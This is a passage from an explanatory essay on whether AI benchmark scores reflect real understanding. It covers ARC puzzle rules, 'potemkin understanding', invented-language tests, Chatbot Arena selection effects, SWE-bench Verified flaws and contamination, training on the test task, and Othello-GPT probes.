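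The rule a model states may still describe only one attempt. When the researchers ran 48 test cases three times, the overall shares of intended, unintended and incorrect rules hardly changed, but a model's rule stayed in the same class across all three runs in only about 55% of cases. Claude may therefore sort colour codes to find the middle of a strip on one attempt and use position on the next.

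### When a different rule works

Beger and colleagues regard unintended rules as a mismatch with the concepts that the puzzles' designers had in mind, not as mistakes. A few demonstrations fit many rules, just as a few points fit many curves. People tend to settle on the same rule because they see objects and look for a simple description of what happens to them. A model that receives digits can use their order as readily as a person can use the height of a shape.

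If understanding means using a concept reliably in new tasks, an unfamiliar rule counts against a model only if it fails on them. The clock network adds with sines and cosines, which people don't do, but it gets practically every sum right. Claude's rule for the middle of a strip fails when two colours change places. A model that had only this rule would not understand "middle", even though it solved the puzzle. The same is probably true of many other unintended rules in the study, since they often relied on spurious patterns or on the numbers used for colours.

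A single right answer cannot show whether the rule would work on the next puzzle of the same kind. Beger, Yi and Mitchell designed a later benchmark, *PotARCin* (2026), to test whether a model can apply a rule it has inferred to closely related puzzles. The games in ARC-AGI-3 include a similar check, because their later levels combine ideas from the earlier ones. A player who gets through one level with a rule that works by accident is likely to waste moves or get stuck in later levels. Accidental rules are therefore a much less plausible explanation for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% than for a right answer to a single grid puzzle.

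## Concepts that models define correctly and apply wrongly

People are unlikely to find the middle of a strip by sorting colour codes, so someone designing a puzzle for people has no reason to guard against that method. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, see the same weakness in every human exam that developers use to test models. Their title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only facades.

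### Why exams work on people

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a concept. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, this is enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner only needs enough questions to catch the misunderstandings that people have.

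The formal version starts with all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* gives each piece of text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts such that, for every *f* in *H*,

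if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

Suppose everyone believes one of three things: that a haiku has a 5-7-5 syllable pattern, that it has a 5-8-5 pattern, or that it is any three-line poem. A single 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set, because only people with the correct belief will say it is not a haiku. Now suppose a model counts any three-line poem as a haiku if it mentions a season. If the test poem doesn't mention one, the model will reject it and pass the exam, even though it would accept a 3-3-3 poem about autumn.

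Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. A model has it if its interpretation agrees with *c* on the whole keystone set but differs from *c* somewhere else. Keystone sets are a valid test for models if models can have only the interpretations in *H*. The likelihood ratio depends on how likely a test-taker is to pass without understanding. Examiners have made this very unlikely for people, but we can't infer from that how likely it is for models. A model that gets 95% on one sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on another, but its score doesn't guarantee success on other tasks that use the same concepts.

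### Defining and using 32 concepts

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested definitions because they assumed that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what it is. Of the models' definitions, 94.2% were correct.

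The models then had to classify examples of the concepts as genuine or not, generate new examples, and edit existing ones, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part. The examples for the biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority decided the right answer.

The failure rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly about concepts it defined correctly. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task, and a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, it gets half of its guesses wrong, so the doubled rate equals the share it guessed. The overall failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating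 and editing, where they did not double the error rate.

The correction is reasonable but easy to misread. A rate of 0.55 means the models classified over 70% of the examples correctly. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing.

Some of the failures may come from the difficulty of judging the examples rather than from misunderstanding the concepts. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models that reasons at length before answering, misclassified about 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of those about biases. You can calculate whether a strategy is dominant, but deciding whether a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism" takes judgment, and a single psychologist might also disagree with the majority fairly often.

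The generation task also had extra requirements. An example of a literary technique might have to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time in game theory, but the requirements there were demanding. One required all the payoffs in a symmetric game to be different, even across players. Taken literally, this is impossible, because two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game get the same payoff.

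### Models that grade themselves

A model could fail at these tasks because it has a consistent but wrong idea of a concept, or because its ideas conflict. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five genuine and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one was genuine. They doubled the rate at which the models' answers disagreed with their original labels, so 1 again corresponds to guessing. The table gives the results for the seven models that took both tests.

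| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Disagreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as wrong ideas, but incoherence doesn't seem to be the main cause. If it were, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which clearly contradicted themselves, should have done worst at using the concepts, but they did better than most. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself and still failed about as often as the others.

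A more general version of self-grading starts with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so it doesn't need a hand-made list of concepts. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them and grades the answers. It also grades versions of the answers in which it has inserted a subtle error. This checks whether it tends to mark everything as correct.

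In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about someone at a family reunion who says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered, "You would be third cousins", but wrongly marked this as incorrect. The brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren second cousins and their great-grandchildren third cousins, so Claude had applied the concept correctly and made its mistake in grading.

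The overall rate was 0.62, which is double the share of grades that differed from the expected ones (about 31%). Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because every disagreement involves some mistake and the grader will miss others. That argument works for the 31% but not for the doubled figure. The rate also depends heavily on how strict the grader is. A model that answered every question correctly but never noticed an error would get a rate of 1, the same as for guessing.

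### Slips, people and newer models

Under the formal definition, one wrong answer outside the keystone set is enough for potemkin understanding, so a person who defines a haiku perfectly but miscounts the syllables once would have it too. Repeating each question would help distinguish slips from misunderstandings, but each model generated only one example per concept for the literary techniques. Haiku and rhymes also depend on sound, which a language model has to infer from tokens.

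The LessWrong post also rejects the assumption that people who can define something can always apply it, although the gap may be smaller in people than in models. Many students could recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium without being able to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concept would not make, but they did not test any people. They also tried a stricter exam that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

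In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) suggest why a model might be able to define a concept but not use it. People who can explain something can usually apply it too. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this link is weaker in language models because of the mixture of mechanisms they described in their earlier paper. They now compare that mixture to a jury whose members change every day and leave only their notes for the next group. The mechanisms that produce a good definition may therefore contribute little when the model writes a haiku, which supports the warning about exams. But a model may also write a bad haiku because other mechanisms overrode a sound one, so failure to use a concept is weak evidence that the model has no grasp of it.

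The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. Related studies have found similar gaps in some newer models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on a game in which sellers compete by choosing locations. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out only once in 135. GPT-5-mini did better. With one type of prompt, it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, though only 25.9% of the time. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares identifying someone's mental state with using it to predict behaviour. It warns that a small gap between the two can mean a model is equally weak at both.

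*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) also found uneven abilities in the stronger models, which had to complete several steps of reasoning about invented physical worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in three of five trials, GPT-5.5 in two and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one. Gemini usually failed at the first step, which the other two always passed. Five trials are too few to rank the models, but the results fit Queloz and Beckmann's view that success at one step is a poor predictor of success at another.

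### Invented languages

Researchers have also tested whether models ever apply a definition in a way that familiar patterns cannot explain. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, which people often take to mean that models can only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests this strong reading with invented languages in which familiar patterns tend to lead to wrong answers. It describes the rules in English and gives no examples of correct output.

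In the hardest language, 0 is the space between words, 9 is "to be", 8 is "cat", 7 is "father" and 3 is a pronoun. Adding a 5 makes a person female and puts a verb in the past tense, so 75 is "mother" and 95 is "was". A 4 makes a pronoun possessive, and a 6 does the same for other words. An exclamation mark on the verb means happy, a hash sign means sad, and a dash ends the sentence. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-, which divides into 354 0 756 0 8 0 95! -. The answer shares no characters with the English sentence, so a model cannot produce it by copying.

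Other tasks control for other shortcuts. One prompt lists rare letter pairs, such as VF and PX, and asks for a story in a language made from them. A second prompt gives the same list but asks for a story in ordinary English. A model that just echoes unusual text should use the pairs about equally often in both stories. In another task, the model adds an irrelevant verb ending in -qw to every clause. One version of the prompt also specifies that this verb should feel random and be unrelated to the main verb. Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, so following this instruction goes against a strong pattern.

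Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for distinctive phrases and answers from some of the tasks. They found only a few matching fragments, all about unrelated subjects such as embroidery files. Predictions based on how often sequences occur in those collections never produced even the first three characters of the correct continuation.

They collected 50 answers per task from each model, using the same Qwen3 model with and without written reasoning. The table gives medians. The maximum similarity is 1, which means identical in the digit language.

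| Model | Rare pairs, English story | Rare pairs, invented language | Verb similarity, "irrelevant" | Verb similarity, "random" | Digit language, similarity to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.06 or less |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0 |
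| Llama 3 | 0% | 0.04% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0 |

(Zimmerman and colleagues call one model GPT-4o in the text but list it as the older GPT-4 in their table of settings. For the rare pairs, they removed repeated instructions and other extra text from the outputs of all the models except Llama 3 and Qwen3 without reasoning.)

The models often followed the rules imperfectly. GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which adds an irrelevant verb but puts the ending on the wrong verb. Qwen3 with reasoning matched the answer key for the digit language exactly in 4 of 50 attempts. But exact matching may be too strict, because under the prompt's rules the exclamation mark attaches directly to the verb stem, which could mean 9!5 instead of 95!. At least three more answers used that order, and their only other error was a stray space.

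Zimmerman and colleagues infer that the models formed abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions. The correct outputs look bizarre as text, but someone who understands the rules could predict them. A few clear successes are enough, because the strong parrot claim is that models cannot form such abstractions at all. The exact translations are hard to explain any other way, since they preserve possession, tense and kinship in symbols that normally mean something else. Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim that the models reason or understand as people do.

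The evidence is weakest for Llama 3, the only model without further training to follow instructions. Its similarity scores for verbs fell as predicted, but it did not reliably use rare pairs more often when asked to, and it showed no sign of following the rules of the digit language. The two versions of Qwen3 have the same weights, yet only the one that reasoned first did well in the digit language. So a model that fails a task without written reasoning may still be able to do it.

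These results are compatible with those of Mancoridis and colleagues. The digit language also tests whether a model can apply definitions, but the prompt supplies them. Qwen3 could apply about 17 rules at once, but it did so too rarely to count as understanding them, if understanding means reliable use.

Zimmerman and colleagues still distrust standard benchmarks, because a plausible answer could come from either the meaning of a question or surface patterns. They point out that models had done well on established tests but struggled with their tasks. OLMo 2, for example, scored 87.6% on GSM8K and 85.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its median similarity in the digit language was zero. They think it more likely that the established tests have poor construct validity than that their own tasks measure something unrelated to reasoning. But the contrast is weaker evidence against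 the benchmarks than they suggest. The digit language is much harder than most instructions people give a model, and without results from people, it is unclear how much a low score on it should count against a high score elsewhere.

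## Leaderboards and coding tests: how scores steer development

A benchmark with poor construct validity misleads people who rely on its results. Burr's complaint that headline scores "reward fit" implies that the scores also change what developers build.

"Reward" can mean two things here. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a program or another model grades a model's attempts at tasks, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly graded behaviour more likely. The grade is the reward. In the everyday sense, a developer's reward for a high score is money and standing. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by the scores on one leaderboard. Developers are supposed to keep benchmark questions out of training, so a headline score normally rewards the developer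 rather than the model, and can affect the weights only through what the developer decides to do next.

When nobody is trying to raise a particular benchmark score, the most likely reason one model beats another is that it is more capable. Once developers try to raise the score, they may find easier ways to do so than improving the model, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of ability. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies his warning to AI.

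### How a score reaches the weights

Benchmark scores can influence a model as early as the choice of training text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Training on the Test Task* that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text through extensive trials scored on benchmarks. If adding exam-like text raises the score in such a trial, the developer has a reason to add more, even while excluding every actual test question. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering.

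Practice tasks for reinforcement learning give developers more freedom, because someone has to invent them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that, from what he had heard, every company had teams producing such tasks. He thought that people wanted their models to look good at release and so took "inspiration from the evals", probably without meaning to.

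Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. He contrasted this student with one who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations on them. He suggested that this training, together with the fact that models generalise poorly, could explain why they did so well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

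This account is informed hearsay about other companies, and Sutskever also offered a different explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. But the account matches what ARC Prize suspects is behind some of the progress on successive versions of its puzzles.

Developers usually end up with several versions of a new model, each better at different things. Singh and colleagues argue that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one becomes the official release. The developer then chooses the conditions under which to report its score, a decision that, unlike the earlier ones, changes only the reported number and not the model. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter concedes that OpenAI's changes to the set-up might be justifiable, but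 says that they made comparison with other systems meaningless.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of ten

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, seems well protected against memorisation. Anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. There is no answer key to leak, and the prompts change every day.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating skill from pairwise contests. On the scale it uses, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share of votes equal to

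1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points to about 52%.

Singh and colleagues examined records of two million of these contests. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

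This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes and will be somewhat too high or too low. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions whose errors follow a normal distribution. Each version has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above its true score. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so the best score has an even chance of exceeding that level. On average, the best score is 1.54 standard deviations too high.

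Singh and colleagues are less convincing about how many points this adds, which depends on the number of votes. They simulated the effect and report gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty. Both can't be right, since testing more versions should add more points. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, so the size of the gain was not evidence about the real leaderboard. By Arena's own analysis, the best of 50 versions would gain around 11 points after 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points in the versions' scores.

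Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by secretly submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points. The table gives the average boost for both values.

| Equal versions tested | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Points, if one standard deviation is 5 | Points, if it is 11 |
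|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

Arena correctly objected that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the difference between them is just statistical noise, but the criticism is that a company allowed to pick the higher score benefits from that noise. Arena's better reply is that voting continues after release. If a boost of 11 points rests on 3,000 votes, another 3,000 new votes should roughly halve it, and another 30,000 should reduce it to about one point. By then, though, the company has already launched the model, and a lead matters most while it is new because it may not last. In November 2024, Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st. Arena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until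 2,000 new votes had come in.

Versions can also differ in ways that voters notice. Two variants of a larger Cohere model, both of which the company considered good candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, a gap a little more than twice its standard error. Arena considers it a good thing that private testing helps companies find their best models, but whether it does depends on what voters prefer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards like this one measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. This conclusion is plausible but goes beyond its evidence, the findings of Singh and colleagues, which concern access and selection and don't measure persuasiveness.

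A training experiment gives stronger evidence that developers can tune a model to Arena. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the site. As that share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard does not represent the site, because it is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. But that correlation comes from models that nobody had trained for this comparison, and Goodhart's warning is that such a correlation may not hold once someone does. The experiment shows that training on data from the site raises scores on a related test, but how far it would raise a model's position on the site itself remains uncertain.

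### SWE-bench Verified

Coding tests avoid the problem of voters' tastes because a program either works or doesn't. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes every hidden test. These tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

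Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure. OpenAI also used tests of this kind to judge how much risk its models might pose by acting autonomously, so the scores mattered for safety as well as publicity.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI stopped reporting its own. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some of the problems are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark.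 If none of those problems can be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can score at most 83.6%.

One faulty problem concerns a tool that draws diagrams of programs. A user asked for it to read Python type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the request, so a model could add the feature correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another problem, the hidden tests cover three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentions only one.

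OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One involved the software Django, and its tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned about the change from text published later.

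To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave a fix down to the line numbers. GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have given hints, although a second model checked the strongest cases for this. Such recall may also come from sources other than the benchmark. Django's corrected code is public and widely used, so a model would still learn many of the fixes even if its developer removed every trace of SWE-bench from the training data.

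The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. Differences of a few points between leading models had therefore become very hard to interpret. This doesn't show that recall caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

Burr's complaint is literally true of the get_annotation problem. A model that remembers the original fix passes, while one that understands the request and writes its own solution probably fails, so a developer who selects by score will favour the model that remembers. The complaint is much less true of most of the other problems, where a passing model has repaired real software. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of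 contamination.

### Training for the kind of test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the kind of test to decide how to train. This raises scores without breaking any rules. A model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice exam, even if none of those questions is on it.

They compared 56 models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. Larger models trained on more text usually score higher, so the researchers had to separate the effect of computation from that of preparation. They fitted the formula

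*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used for its main training, and *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy stays at *r* until log *C* passes a threshold *c*, then rises at a rate *α*. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report practices of this kind, and 0 for older ones. The main quantity of interest, *θ*, is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

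The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it again, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models improved a lot, and some that had scored no better than guessing gained more than ten points. Newer models improved little, presumably because they had already had similar practice.

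Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found a result that contamination would not easily explain. Newer models had no significant advantage on two other benchmarks, one of school-level questions and one of common sense, in which a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When the researchers presented the same questions in the style of MMLU, listing the options and asking for a choice, newer models had a large advantage. When they scored MMLU by the most probable continuation instead, the newer models' advantage on it disappeared. The newer models had mostly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, since they should have kept some of their lead if they had memorised MMLU's answers or simply known more.

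The mathematics result can be read more favourably, because six hundred thousand worked problems teach a model some mathematics as well as the style of the test. That practice is useful to anyone who wants a model to solve such problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard it as cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which helped the runners who did it. The organisers did not ban the training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose preparing every model equally before comparing them.

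### When rankings survive and scores do not

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He defends them in his book on the subject, arguing that a model's score may be a poor guide to how well it will do elsewhere, but that the ranking of models often carries over.

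The standard example is ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the 2012 contest where a neural network's victory set off the current interest in deep learning. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect a new set of test photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order, so seven years of competition had not led researchers to prefer the wrong models. Roelofs and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Kaggle contests they examined, which used hidden test data. If all the scores are too high by similar amounts, a developer who keeps the top-scoring model still makes the right choice.

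This defence assumes that the competing models were prepared for the test in much the same way, which is no longer true of language models. ImageNet came with its own training photographs, and competitors generally used them. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and most keep it secret. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues equalised the preparation of 56 models, the models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

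Hardt therefore thinks the defence fails for language models as developers release them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, state that existing benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways even when the benchmarks are meant to measure similar skills. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives an example with GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. The two rankings differed considerably, but agreed much better after every model received the same short period of reinforcement learning on the test's own questions, without separate training data.

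One standard check on construct validity is whether tests of the same ability agree. The two mathematics tests agree poorly on untreated models and much better on models given equal preparation. This suggests that the models' unequal practice is more of a problem than the questions are. Testing after equal preparation shows which model would be best after further training, which matters to a company that plans to adapt one. It is less useful to someone who uses a chatbot as it comes and needs to know how good it is now, including whatever it gained from practice.

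### Validity reviews and Epoch AI's own work

In 2021, before chatbots became popular, Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that no fixed set of tasks could represent general ability, and that it was a mistake to treat benchmarks such as ImageNet as if they did. The later review by Bean and colleagues found that evidence of validity was often missing and that only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Without such tests, readers can't tell a real lead from the kind of noise that separated the two copies of Cohere's model.

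Reviews of individual benchmarks are no more encouraging. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI graded one new benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge four others. But a missing argument for validity doesn't prove that a test is invalid. To find out whether scores mislead, researchers have to compare them with performance on the work they are supposed to predict.

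Epoch AI maintains an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, which hides some differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra reached a record 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

For comparison with real work, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its employees do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by its usual standards. In the first round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

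The next round included their successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

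The index had risen for both companies' models in the meantime. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's models did much better on Epoch AI's tasks than before, while OpenAI's did not improve at all, despite similar gains on the benchmarks. An index score could not have predicted that difference.

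However, the test has only 11 tasks, so an average lead of 17 points is 187 points in total, which three or four bad results could produce. The tasks also reflect one research group's needs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it described the model as poor at software engineering. The two tests of professional work therefore differ on which model is better.

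A gap between benchmark scores and performance at work also doesn't have to come from tuning. Hong and colleagues compare some training to teaching a student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, but they give other causes too. Designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they base the difficulty on what earlier models could do instead of what people can do. A multiple-choice exam would fail to test whether a model can pick out the important findings even if no developer had prepared for it.

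### Whether chasing scores crowds out understanding

Inflated scores don't establish that fit and understanding trade off against each other, although Burr's wording suggests that they do. Suppose ten versions of a model differ in real ability, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and in advantages that help only on the test, with a standard deviation of 4. If the two are unrelated, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5, and the highest-scoring version will be about 7.7 points above average. Each part contributes in proportion to its variance, so about 2.8 of those points come from ability (9/25) and 4.9 from advantages that help only on the test. The lead in score is much larger than the gain in ability, but the developer has still picked a version with above-average ability.

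The result is different if whatever helps on the test also harms ability, perhaps because practice for the test takes up training that would have taught something more general. With these invented figures, the winner's expected ability falls below average only if the correlation between ability and test-specific advantage is lower than −0.75. A weaker negative correlation slows progress without reversing it. If test-specific advantages varied much more than ability did, the threshold would be closer to zero.

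To measure the conflict, researchers would need two models with the same starting point and the same amount of training, only one of which was developed to raise a benchmark score. They would then test both on something neither developer had aimed at. Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data comes fairly close. They found large gains on ArenaHard and only limited benefits on other tasks, as one would expect if most of the improvement was specific to the test. If training for the benchmark crowded out other abilities, performance on the other tasks would get worse.

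The study of 56 models offers some evidence that preparing newer models for tests did not reduce their general ability. If it had, they should have scored lower than the older models once all of them had the same preparation, but they scored equally well. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this with the same kinds of test that developers had prepared the models for. A model could do equally well on those and still have become worse at recognising a paraphrase or applying a definition to a new case.

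## Planetary orbits and board games: looking for what a model has learned

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings to see what it has learned. A language model's training does not determine how it predicts the next token. It might only learn which sequences tend to follow which, or it might develop a world model, an internal representation of the structure that generates the data, and predict from that. This is hard to check with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the structure that generates it, but easier with board games and simulated planets, where the experimenters know the rules.

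### Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data for the model, Othello-GPT, consisted only of lists of moves. The model had a token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, but no information that the squares form a grid, that discs have colours or that some moves are illegal.

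After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29%. It had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on the square C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To test whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small separate network that learns to work out some property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The probe classified every square as empty, black or white, and at the best layer it got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, so most of the probe's success depended on what the model had learned.

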